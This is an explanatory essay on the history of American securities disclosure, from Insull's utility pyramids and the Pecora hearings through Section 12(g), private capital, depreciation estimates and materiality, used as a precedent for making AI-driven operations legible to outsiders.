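# Securities disclosure and accounting standards as precedents for making AI-driven operations legible

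## How American corporations were made to report

A company that sells shares or bonds to the public in the United States must publish accounts of its business every year, in a standard form and with an outside auditor's opinion. Congress created this duty after the stock market crash of 1929, through the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), administers both acts, and most other countries now have a similar system.

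Such a system aims for legibility, the degree to which outsiders can see and understand what an organisation does. It relies on compelled disclosure, meaning that the law requires an organisation to publish information whether or not it wants to. A company can still file thousands of pages without helping readers understand what it does.

The same problem now arises with AI-driven operations, the activities of a firm or public body in which AI systems take a large share of the decisions and actions. If a lender leaves its loan decisions to AI agents, they may settle more cases in an hour than a regulator could read in a year. The reasons for a refusal depend on billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read like a memo. No loan officer remembers the case, so a court has no one to question about it. The lender may also replace the model overnight, so that earlier explanations no longer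 fit new decisions. Even the lender's managers may be unable to say what their business is doing, a difficulty that some of the largest American companies also had in the 1920s.

### What a shareholder could learn in the 1920s

Before 1933, no general federal law required companies to publish accounts. Railways and banks reported to their own regulators, but most other companies largely decided for themselves what to tell shareholders.

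Samuel Insull's electricity group is the best-known case. Insull ran Chicago's electricity supply and by the late 1920s controlled local power companies in more than thirty states. Cudahy and Henderson (2005) estimate in *From Insull to Enron* that he controlled over half a billion dollars of capital with a stake of less than $30 million, though estimates of both figures vary widely.

Insull managed this through holding companies, which mainly own shares in other companies. Someone with 51 per cent of a holding company controls every company in which it has 51 per cent, and so on down the pyramid. The local gas and electricity suppliers were at the bottom. SEC commissioner Robert Healy (1939) explained in a speech that they were the only companies in such a structure with physical plant or real earning power. Insull's two top companies sat above six further layers.

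Most layers had borrowed heavily, so one company's accounts could understate the risk to its shareholders. Suppose a power company earns $10 million a year. Holding company A owns it and owes $6 million a year to bondholders and to preferred shareholders, who receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. Holding company B owns A, receives the remaining $4 million and owes $3 million a year of its own, which leaves $1 million for B's ordinary shareholders. An investor who reads only B's accounts can see that a 25% fall in B's income would wipe out this profit, but not that a 10% fall in the power company's earnings would be enough to cause it. To see that, the investor needs consolidated accounts, which combine the income and debts of the whole group as if it were one company.

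Insull's flagship, Middle West Utilities, issued no consolidated statements. In 1927 the economist William Ripley tried to work out how far revenue would have to fall at various holding companies before they stopped paying dividends. Cudahy and Henderson report that for Middle West he could enter only "no consolidated statements" and "not calculable". A year earlier, a committee of the Investment Bankers Association had complained that many utility holding companies sold securities without stating clearly what they and their subsidiaries already owed. This did not deter buyers, and shares in Insull Utility Investments, one of the two companies at the top of Insull's group, rose from $30 to $147 in the first eight months of 1929, according to American Heritage.

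The figures that the group did publish depended on Insull's preferences. In 1929 an independent auditor concluded that the companies were overstating their profits because they valued dividends paid in shares at the market price. Insull wrote to the auditing firm that it should have talked to him before ruling on so serious a subject. After they discussed it, his view prevailed.

During the Depression, the electricity industry's revenues fell by only 6 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for manufacturers, but Insull's pyramid was so indebted that even this caused trouble. Insull had also bought out a rival investor with borrowed money and pledged his top companies' shares as security, so when share prices fell the New York banks took control. They brought in a new auditor, Arthur Andersen, who changed the method of depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on plant. Insull had used a more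 lenient system of reserves for retiring old equipment, while Andersen charged an equal share of the cost every year, as industrial companies commonly did. By Andersen's method, Middle West was insolvent and had never earned any money. Insull's biographer Forrest McDonald regarded this as a pretext for the bankers, and expert accountants later defended Insull's bookkeeping in court. Whoever was right, shareholders had no way of knowing that the company's entire record of profit depended on which method it used.

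The Insull group went into receivership in 1932. Cudahy and Henderson write that the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders were wiped out. But they also cite a more careful calculation by the historian Arthur Taylor, who found that the public held $2.65 billion of the group's securities in 1932 and had lost $638 million of it, or 24 per cent, when the last reorganisation ended in 1946. Nearly all the loss fell on the group's upper layers.

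Prosecutors tried Insull three times and failed each time to convict him. One juror, a former sheriff, said he had never heard of crooks who kept honest records of their whole scheme. The verdicts suggest that a company can be illegible without anyone committing a crime. Insull's companies kept books, but investors had no right to see the part that mattered. Another collapse of 1932 looked more like plain fraud. *Ivar Kreuger and IMCO* (Kramer and Previts, 2015) describes the bankruptcy of the Swedish holding company Kreuger & Toll and its American subsidiary, which the bondholders' lawyers accused of overstating its income.

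### The Pecora hearings

Between 1929 and 1932, the total value of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange fell from $90 billion to $16 billion. About half of the $50 billion in stock that companies had issued since the First World War turned out to be worth little or nothing.

In March 1932 the Senate told its banking committee to investigate. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* recounts that the first witness, Exchange president Richard Whitney, assured the senators that the Exchange was "a perfect institution". The committee made almost no progress for eleven months. According to the U.S. Senate's account, bankers repeatedly refused to hand over records, and witnesses easily evaded questions.

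This changed in January 1933, when the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel. Pecora used subpoenas (orders to testify or produce documents) to obtain files from the big New York banks, and he put their heads on the witness stand, including J.P. Morgan Jr. and Charles Mitchell of National City Bank. According to DocsTeach's *Ferdinand Pecora, Chairman Duncan Fletcher, and Witness J.P. Morgan Jr*, the testimony covered insider trading, tax evasion and favourable deals for public officials. Much of what Pecora exposed was legal at the time. In a passage reproduced in Novel Investor's *Wall Street Under Oath by Ferdinand Pecora*, he later described how bankers held up the price of a new security on the Exchange until they had sold it all, then let it drop.

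Pecora questioned Owen Young, the chairman of General Electric, about Insull's group of companies. Young had tried to broker a rescue between Insull and the banks. He confessed that he had "a feeling of helplessness" when he began to examine the group. He doubted that Insull himself had been able to understand it in the end, and asked how an ordinary buyer of shares in the companies at the top could be expected to.

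The hearings informed investors only after the money was lost, and a subpoena reaches only the people an investigator thinks to question. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition agency, had been investigating the utilities since 1928, in an inquiry that took seven years and filled more than eighty volumes. Congress now wanted companies to disclose the same kind of information routinely, before anyone suspected them of wrongdoing.

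### The Acts of 1933 and 1934

President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the first law on 29 March 1933, less than four weeks after taking office. A federal law was needed because sellers could escape state securities laws by mailing their offers across state lines. The Investment Bankers Association had been advising its members to do so since 1915.

The Securities Act of 1933 requires an issuer (an organisation that sells securities) to file a registration statement with a government agency before selling to the public. The statement describes the business, its existing shares and debts, what the managers and the underwriting bankers will be paid, and how the money will be used. It also includes accounts certified by an independent accountant. The bankers' committee had found much of this information missing in 1926. Buyers receive a prospectus, a shorter document drawn from the registration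 statement. The issuer must wait after filing before it can sell, and the agency can block the sale if the statement is false or incomplete. The *White House Statement on Securities Legislation* (1933) described the duty as filing information "which must be true", with criminal punishment for violations. Investors who buy on a false registration statement can also sue.

But a registration statement goes out of date, and most trading takes place between investors, years after the company sold the shares. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore requires continuing reports from companies whose securities the public already holds. The day before Roosevelt proposed the act, he received a report, preserved in Archives of the Century's *Stock Market Control*, that recommended accounting and reporting standards for corporations. Resistance was stronger the second time. In *Letter on Federal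 Supervision of Securities Sales*, Roosevelt (1934) complained that he was receiving a flood of letters and telegrams that seemed to come from a single source, as part of the most organised campaign he had met against any such proposal in the past year.

The 1934 Act also created the SEC, which took over the 1933 Act from the Federal Trade Commission. Pecora served briefly as one of its first commissioners. Congress gave the commission five seats, of which the president's party may hold at most three. The shareholder advocate Andrew Behar pointed out in *A one-person quorum* (2026) that only two seats were filled by October 2026, neither by a Democrat.

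Congress authorized the breakup of the utility pyramids instead of relying on disclosure, evidently because it thought some structures were too complicated to be worth explaining. Fifty-three utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities had gone into bankruptcy or receivership after the crash, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, and three groups controlled nearly half of the country's electricity. A third statute, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, empowered the SEC to break up such groups, and the three eventually became about forty-five regional, state and local companies.

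### Disclosure instead of merit review

Congress also had the model of merit review, under which a state official judges whether an investment is sound and forbids its sale if it is not. Kansas had introduced such a law in 1911, and many states had followed.

Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, said the federal government should do nothing that anyone could take for a guarantee that a security would keep its value. He wanted it to insist on "full publicity and information" and to add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that the buyer must beware. He told reporters that the securities bill would not stop anyone from gambling on a gold mine, but that the buyer would at least know that what the promoters had said about the mine was true.

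Because of this choice, the cover of every prospectus still carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and telling a buyer otherwise is a crime.

Disclosure has practical advantages over merit review. An official who can forbid a sale needs to be a better judge of businesses than the people investing in them, and gets blamed for approving a failure but seldom for blocking a success. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because its officials considered the shares too risky at the price. Under disclosure, the official checks only whether the statement is complete and true, and investors decide whether to buy.

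It also assumes that somebody will read the statement and act on it. Cudahy and Henderson doubt this. They argue that rational investors in the 1920s had reason enough to distrust Insull's securities because the crucial figures were missing, but people bought them because they trusted Insull, so more disclosure would not necessarily have helped. The rise in the share price two years after Ripley's warning supports their view. But a warning that a risk cannot be calculated is weaker than a published figure for it, and nobody published one for Middle West, so the Insull case cannot settle the matter. Their second case, the energy trader Enron, is harder to answer. Enron filed extensive reports with the SEC up to its collapse in 2001, and analysts who admitted they could not follow them kept recommending the shares.

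### The main filings

Four forms carry most of what American companies disclose:

- Form S-1 is the standard registration statement, which a company files before it first sells shares to the public.
- Form 10-K is the annual report, with audited accounts. It dates from 1935.
- Form 10-Q is the quarterly report, which a company files for each of the first three quarters of its year. An outside accountant reviews its figures but does not audit them.
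- Form 8-K reports certain important events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, soon after they happen. It dates from 1936.

The SEC has changed how often companies must report several times, according to its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). From 1946 certain companies had to report their sales every quarter. The SEC dropped this requirement in 1953, introduced a brief half-yearly report in 1955, and replaced that with the much fuller quarterly 10-Q in 1970. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies choose to return to half-yearly reports, arguing that lower costs might persuade more of them to join or stay on the public markets. By 8 August, 99.5 per cent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the idea, according to a count in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors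 argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harm.

### The working parts

The forms are the visible end of a larger mechanism with eight parts:

- Coverage: which organisations must report.
- Content: what they must report, and in what units.
- Standards: the rules for turning events into figures. For American public companies these are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).
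- Records: the books behind the figures, and the procedures that keep the books accurate.
- Audit: the check by an outside accountant, which Congress left to private firms.
- Liability: the right of investors to sue over false statements.
- Enforcement: the power of public authorities to investigate and punish.
- Readers: the analysts, journalists, lenders and competitors who use the reports.

Suppose the head of a holding company wanted to repeat Insull's trick today and report as profit the shares that a subsidiary had handed over as a dividend. If the company had no duty to report, outsiders might never see the figure. If it had, it would have to consolidate its accounts, which cancels payments between parent and subsidiary, so the managers would first have to pass the subsidiary off as a separate business. They would also have to describe the shares as something else, because GAAP does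 not treat a dividend paid in a company's own shares as income to the shareholder. Someone in the accounts department would have to enter the false description in the books, with a document to support it, and the auditor would have to miss it or give way, as Insull's did after one discussion. The directors and officers who signed the annual report would risk a lawsuit from investors, and the SEC's staff would have to let the filing pass. Every analyst who compared the company's profit with its cash would also have to neglect to ask why only the profit had grown.

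## Which organisations must report

An American company must start publishing its accounts when it sells securities in a registered public offering, lists them on an exchange, or has both substantial assets and many shareholders. A company that meets none of these conditions can usually keep its accounts private, however large it grows or however many people rely on it. Anthropic kept its accounts private until October 2026, and OpenAI still does.

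### The three triggers

Section 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a company to file annual and quarterly reports once its registration statement takes effect. Section 12(b) imposes the same duty on companies that list on an exchange. Companies choose whether to make a registered offering or list, and before 1964 only these steps created a duty to report. A company with thousands of shareholders did not have to report if it had never made a registered offering and dealers traded its shares "over the counter", away from the exchanges.

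Congress closed this gap in 1964 with Section 12(g), which applies whether or not a company wants public investors. The SEC lawyer Shipman explained the new test to Texas bar associations in *The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* (1964). The test covered any company with more than $1 million of assets and at least 750 holders of one class of its shares, a threshold that would fall to 500 holders two years later. It did not subtract debts from assets, so even an insolvent company could be covered. Companies counted their holders only on the last day of the financial year and counted each class of shares separately, so a company with 400 holders in each of two classes was not covered.

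The SEC later raised the asset figure, and Congress raised the number of holders in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The later figures here come from the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*:

| From | Assets above | Holders of one class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | $1 million | 750 |
| 1966 | $1 million | 500 |
| 1982 | $3 million | 500 |
| 1986 | $5 million | 500 |
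| 1996 | $10 million | 500 |
| 2012 | $10 million | 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors |

Accredited investors are institutions and people whom the SEC presumes able to protect their own interests, mainly because they have an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in net worth, excluding their home. After inflation, today's $10 million asset threshold is worth roughly the same as the $1 million threshold of 1964, so the rule has loosened mainly in the number of holders it allows. The JOBS Act also excludes shares that employees received as pay from the count.

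The old limit of 500 mattered to technology companies because they pay their staff partly in shares. Google passed it in 2003 and filed for its public offering on 29 April 2004, the last day the law allowed. Facebook passed it in 2011 and listed in May 2012, a month after Congress changed the rule.

A company can also stop reporting once it has fewer than 300 holders, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed at or below $10 million for three years. For banks, the threshold is fewer than 1,200 holders. The company must also have left its exchange and have no recent registered offering. It can then file a short form, and its reporting stops at once.

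### Counting holders "of record"

Section 12(g) counts holders of record, which generally means the names on the company's list of shareholders. A corporation, partnership or trust on that list counts as one holder, however many people have a stake in it. In 1964 the SEC proposed separately counting each customer whose shares were held in a broker's name, but Shipman noted that this part of the proposal had drawn numerous comments, and the final rule left it out.

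Take a private company with $5 billion of assets and one class of shares:

| Who has a stake | People | Holders of record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accredited investors who hold shares directly | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other investors who hold shares directly | 300 | 300 |
| Employees paid in shares | 6,000 | 0 |
| Investors in one fund that owns shares | 40,000 | 1 |
| Total | 47,500 | 1,501 |

The company has 47,500 people with money at stake but does not have to report. If the fund's investors held their shares directly, 41,500 people would count toward the reporting threshold. Under the 1966 rule, the employees alone would have been enough to require the company to report.

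One closed-end fund held its $134 million exposure to Anthropic, about 18 per cent of the fund's assets, through a special-purpose vehicle, an entity that exists only to own the stake, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The fund is registered and reports to the SEC under a separate law, but it reports on its own portfolio, not on the company's business. A private vehicle with 40,000 members would itself have to register under Section 12(g), so organisers set up several vehicles and keep each one below the limit.

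As a safeguard, the rule requires a company to count the people behind an arrangement if it knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement serves primarily to get round the reporting duty. "Primarily" is hard to prove, because such an arrangement usually has some other use, such as giving small investors access to shares they could not buy alone. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs planned one to sell up to $1.5 billion of Facebook shares to its clients. It withdrew the offer from American clients after press coverage put the sale's private status in doubt, an issue that falls under a different rule. In the JOBS Act, Congress asked the SEC whether it needed more power to enforce the safeguard, and SEC staff answered that it did not.

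### Raising money without reporting

Section 12(g) matters more because companies no longer need to raise money from the public. The Securities Act of 1933 always exempted sales "not involving any public offering", but it did not define them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the exemption depended on whether the buyers could "fend for themselves", which left companies unsure which sales qualified. A company that wrongly relied on the exemption could have to refund every buyer.

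Regulation D removed most of the guesswork in 1982. Under its Rule 506, a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, plus up to 35 others who understand the risks. If all the buyers are accredited, the company does not have to give them any particular information. It files only a brief notice with the SEC. The income and wealth tests for accreditation have barely changed since then, so inflation has made them easier to meet every year. SEC staff calculated in 2023 that the share of households that qualified had risen from about 2 per cent in 1983 to more than 18 per cent.

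Buyers of private securities still had trouble reselling them. In 1990 Rule 144A allowed large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million of securities, to trade them with one another straight away. Companies have used it mostly for bonds.

State law remained an obstacle, because a company with investors in ten states had to satisfy ten sets of rules. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 stopped states from requiring registration of Rule 506 offerings. It also created a new kind of private fund for wealthy investors. Private funds had previously been limited to 100 investors, but the new kind could grow to the Section 12(g) limit before it had to report.

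The JOBS Act then allowed companies to advertise private offerings if they sold only to accredited investors and took reasonable steps to verify that status. In March 2025 the SEC's staff made verification easier by accepting a large minimum investment, such as $200,000 for an individual, as sufficient in most cases. The same year the staff dropped its position that closed-end funds with more than 15 per cent of their assets in private funds should sell only to accredited investors, so ordinary savers can now put more money into companies that disclose nothing to them directly.

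In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for its heaviest reporting category to $2 billion of publicly held shares and giving newly listed companies a five-year transition. About 81 per cent of public companies would get lighter duties, according to regalert.today's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). The law firm Dechert explains that these companies would no longer have to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls or hold advisory votes on executive pay. A companion proposal would make it easier for listed companies of any size to sell more shares. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, think it could be the most significant change to the offering rules in over twenty years.

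### Why the number of listed companies halved

The number of companies listed on American exchanges peaked in 1996, the year of the National Securities Markets Improvement Act. In *The U.S. Listing Gap*, published in 2017, Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz counted 8,025 in that year and 4,101 in 2012, while listings in the rest of the world rose. They estimated how many listed companies a country should have, given its wealth, population and quality of institutions, and found that the United States had thousands fewer than that.

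The decline in listings was already six years old when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened audits and internal controls after Enron. Executives tend to attribute the decline to regulation of public companies, and this Act is the law most often blamed. Doidge and his colleagues attributed slightly less than half of the gap to companies leaving the exchanges at an unusual rate, mostly through acquisitions, and the rest to a shortage of new listings.

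A business bought by a listed company stays partly visible, unlike one that withdraws. Its figures go into the buyer's consolidated accounts, though readers may no longer be able to pick them out. So a halving in the number of listed companies overstates the loss of legibility, perhaps by a lot.

Mergers may also explain part of the shortage of new listings. *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, by Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu, reports that an average of 310 companies a year went public between 1980 and 2000, but only 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. It argues that small companies increasingly earn more by selling themselves to a large one, which already has the sales force and other products to exploit an invention quickly (economies of scope). On this view, a start-up sells because it would be a weak independent business, and cheaper reporting would not persuade it to go public instead.

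Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa put more weight on private money. Their 2020 paper, *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, uses the fact that the 1996 act mainly helped start-ups raising large, late rounds, which need investors from many states. After 1996, late-stage companies became more likely, relative to early-stage ones, to find investors outside their home state. Both groups went through the internet boom, so the boom alone does not easily account for the difference. In their view, founders generally want to stay private for longer to keep control, and plentiful capital gave them the bargaining power to do it. Ewens and Farre-Mensa therefore do not regard the result as a failure of the stock market.

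Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu estimated compliance costs in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* from how companies bunch just below the size at which a rule starts to apply. These costs came to about 4 per cent of market value for the median public company, but their rise accounted for only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

Companies that choose to stop reporting give some idea of what reporting is worth to outsiders. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (2008), by Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang, examined firms that stopped reporting to the SEC while investors went on trading their shares. This is possible because a company with thousands of investors may have fewer than 300 holders of record. The paper found that the number of firms going dark surged after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that their share prices fell by about 10 per cent on average. Some of these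 firms were in distress and wanted to save money, but others had controlling insiders and weak governance, and Leuz, Triantis and Wang suspect that those insiders wanted less scrutiny. The fall in price is not a clean measure of the value of disclosure, since investors may also have read the decision as bad news about the business.

These explanations apply to different companies. Costs matter most to small firms, and a merger suits a start-up with one good product. Neither explains why a developer with tens of billions of dollars in the bank would wait to go public. The most likely reason is the supply of private capital. If so, the SEC's 2026 proposals may encourage smaller companies to list but would have done little to speed up Anthropic's listing.

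Elisabeth de Fontenay describes a further consequence in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017). Private companies and their investors use what public companies disclose, for instance to judge a fair price, without contributing anything in return. As more companies stay private, everyone has less of this information, including private investors. Staying private may make sense for each company and still make the market as a whole harder to understand.

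### AI companies before and after listing

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It was worth more than almost any listed company, but the public had never seen its accounts. On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, which gave it "the option to go public". The company must publish such a draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, nearly five months after the draft, and trading began on 19 November.

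Until then, outsiders had to work from other companies' reports. Capefearadvisors found that Amazon's filings recorded $8 billion of notes it had bought from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. But when Fortune published *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* in June 2026, it was still waiting for the listing to reveal the size of their stakes. Amazon turned out to own nearly 15 per cent of the company and Google almost 14 per cent. The few facts available before the listing came from companies that had to report, which illustrates de Fontenay's point.

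A leading developer has little need for the stock market. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). While selling shares to the public in its offering, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* explains that combining public and private sales used to be difficult because the SEC treated a public filing as an advertisement, and advertising disqualified most private sales. The JOBS Act removed much of that problem.

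SpaceX listed in June 2026 after 24 years as a private company. It raised $75 billion, which Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) called the largest initial offering on record, though Anthropic's offering has since broken that record. SpaceX had recently merged with the AI developer xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*), so xAI's results are now published as part of the accounts of a rocket and satellite company.

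OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, which ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June. Six months later there is still no public prospectus. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Investors have put more than $180 billion into the company, over twice what SpaceX raised. The listing is now due in the first half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion more in the meantime. Outsiders would most want to see inside a developer when the public is alarmed about safety, but under American law that alarm also gave OpenAI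 a good reason to delay the listing that would let them do so.

OpenAI is an even clearer case of a disclosure duty lapsing with a change of funding. It began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations, and American charities must make their annual tax returns public. Its 2016 return showed that it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to take money from investors, and most of the work moved there. The charity's return for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, showed about $44,000 of revenue.

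### Duties that do not depend on funding

British law ties the duty to report to incorporation. Nearly every limited company, listed or not, must file annual accounts with a public registry, Companies House, where anyone can read them for free. The usual justification is limited liability. Shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts if it fails, so the people who deal with it should be able to check whether it can pay. Parliament abolished an exemption for family companies in 1967.

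The rule has already produced information about DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind has never sold shares to the public, but its British company reported a loss of £470 million for 2018, and a first profit of £44 million for 2020 on revenue of £826 million. Its listed American parent, Alphabet, did not publish these figures in its annual reports. The figures have a weakness, since the revenue came from other Alphabet companies and the group could decide how much to pay. Still, the accounts gave outsiders an idea of how fast the laboratory was growing and what it spent on staff.

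Companies can avoid disclosure under the British system too. Small companies can leave out their profit and loss account, and most companies with unlimited liability file nothing. Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya, in *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure*, found that private firms in Europe kept themselves just under the size at which they would have had to reveal more. A company can also incorporate elsewhere. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware does not make private companies publish accounts.

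American law has its own exception in banking. Every bank with federally insured deposits must file quarterly financial reports, which regulators publish, even if a single family owns the bank and its shares aren't traded on a stock market. A bank could escape this duty only by giving up insured deposits, and it would then lose most of its business.

A duty to make AI-driven operations legible would need a trigger of this kind. The lender that leaves its loan decisions to AI agents might belong to a private fund, a listed group or a state, and a refused borrower has the same interest in understanding how it operates whoever owns it. Securities law would apply to the lender directly only if it sold its own securities. Otherwise, the law would cover it at most as part of a listed owner's accounts. The duty could instead apply to organisations that train powerful models, or that let AI systems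 make certain kinds of decisions about people in the country, wherever those organisations are incorporated. Some AI laws already use computation and revenue as thresholds.

Drafters of such a trigger could also learn from the gaps in Section 12(g). The law should measure activity over the whole year rather than on its last day, because a developer could schedule its training runs around that date. It should add up everything under common control, because otherwise a company could divide its agents among subsidiaries as easily as investors divide themselves among investment vehicles. It should also keep the duty in place for some years after an organisation falls below the threshold, since the models it trained may still be making decisions.

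## What must be reported, and in what units

A reporting company must turn a year of purchases, sales and promises into something an outsider can check. Accountants do this mostly by expressing everything in money.

### Why a stranger can check a company's accounts

When a company reports in money, it can add up unlike things, such as a warehouse, a patent and an unpaid invoice, and readers can compare the total with last year's or a competitor's. The total leaves out anything without a price, such as whether the warehouse is safe to work in.

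Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, a method that Italian merchants were using by about 1300. When a company pays $100 million for servers, the bookkeeper adds $100 million to equipment and subtracts $100 million from cash. What the company owns must therefore equal what it owes plus the owners' stake. A manager who invents $10 million of profit also has to invent something the company owns or hide a debt, and an auditor can check for either.

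Under accrual accounting, a company records revenue when it earns it and costs when it uses up what it bought, regardless of when cash changes hands. For example, it spreads the price of a server, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use the server.

Suppose shareholders put $100 million into a new company, which spends it all on servers. In its first year the company collects $60 million from customers and pays $20 million for staff and electricity. Its managers must estimate how long the servers will last. Ignoring tax, the accounts for that year look like this, in millions of dollars:

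| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Staff and electricity | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Depreciation | −33.3 | −16.7 |
| **Profit** | **6.7** | **23.3** |
| Cash at year end | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Servers at year end | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| **Total owned** | **106.7** | **123.3** |
| **Owners' stake (100 plus profit)** | **106.7** | **123.3** |

Assuming the longer life more than triples the reported profit, although the company has the same computers and the same cash. If the servers run for six years and earn the same amount each year, total profit is $140 million under either assumption, and only the timing differs. But if they are worthless after three years, a company that assumed six must write off the remaining $50 million at once. A fast-growing company can delay the drop in profit because it keeps adding new servers whose depreciation it also understates.

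Double-entry bookkeeping catches an invented asset but not an optimistic estimate, because the columns still balance. Insull and Arthur Andersen disagreed over this kind of estimate for power stations.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. He estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, arguing that AI chips go out of date within two or three years. Alphabet and Microsoft had earlier lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. That same month Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace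 of AI development. The chipmaker Nvidia replied to Burry that chips it had launched in 2020 were still in heavy use.

The dispute over how long the chips last has continued in 2026, and nobody can settle it until the chips have aged. But companies must publish the useful lives they assume and the effect of any important change to them, so an outsider who thinks the chips will last three years can recalculate the depreciation.

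### What is important enough to disclose

No company could report everything that happens to it. Materiality is the test of whether a fact is important enough that the company must disclose it.

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A shareholder complained that a document asking for votes on a takeover had omitted facts about how far the buyer already controlled the company. The lower court had treated any fact that a shareholder might consider important as material. The Supreme Court feared this standard would lead managers to bury shareholders in trivia. It held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

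That left the problem of events that may never happen. Basic Inc., an industrial manufacturer, denied three times that it was negotiating a merger and then announced one in December 1978. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The company wanted a bright line, a fixed threshold that alone decides the matter, under which merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court refused and told judges to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. A 10 per cent chance of losing $2 billion has an expected cost of $200 million, whereas a 90 per cent chance of losing $20 million has one of only $18 million, so the unlikely event may be the material one. The Court gave no figure at which the answer becomes yes. (It also made it easier for investors to sue as a group.)

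Many accountants still relied on a numerical threshold, treating any error below 5 per cent of profit as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999, the SEC's staff accepted 5 per cent as a first step but not as the whole test. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, raises the managers' bonuses or hides an unlawful transaction. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $99 million, and it earns $98 million but reports $100 million. The error is only about 2 per cent, but it hides the company's failure to meet the analysts' forecast.

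### How often companies report

American public companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. Under the SEC's proposal of May 2026, a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The new form would require the same kinds of information as the quarterly report (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). A company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its annual report (Taft, *SEC Proposal on Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026).

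The SEC expects its proposal for optional semi-annual reporting to lower costs, increase listings and reduce the time managers spend on paperwork, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026). President Trump has argued for the change since his first term. Supporters say that quarterly reports make executives manage investors' expectations rather than the business.

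Three bodies representing investment professionals warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, argues that giving companies more reporting options may also leave the market less standardised. If one retailer reports in April and its rival in August, an analyst cannot compare their spring sales until August.

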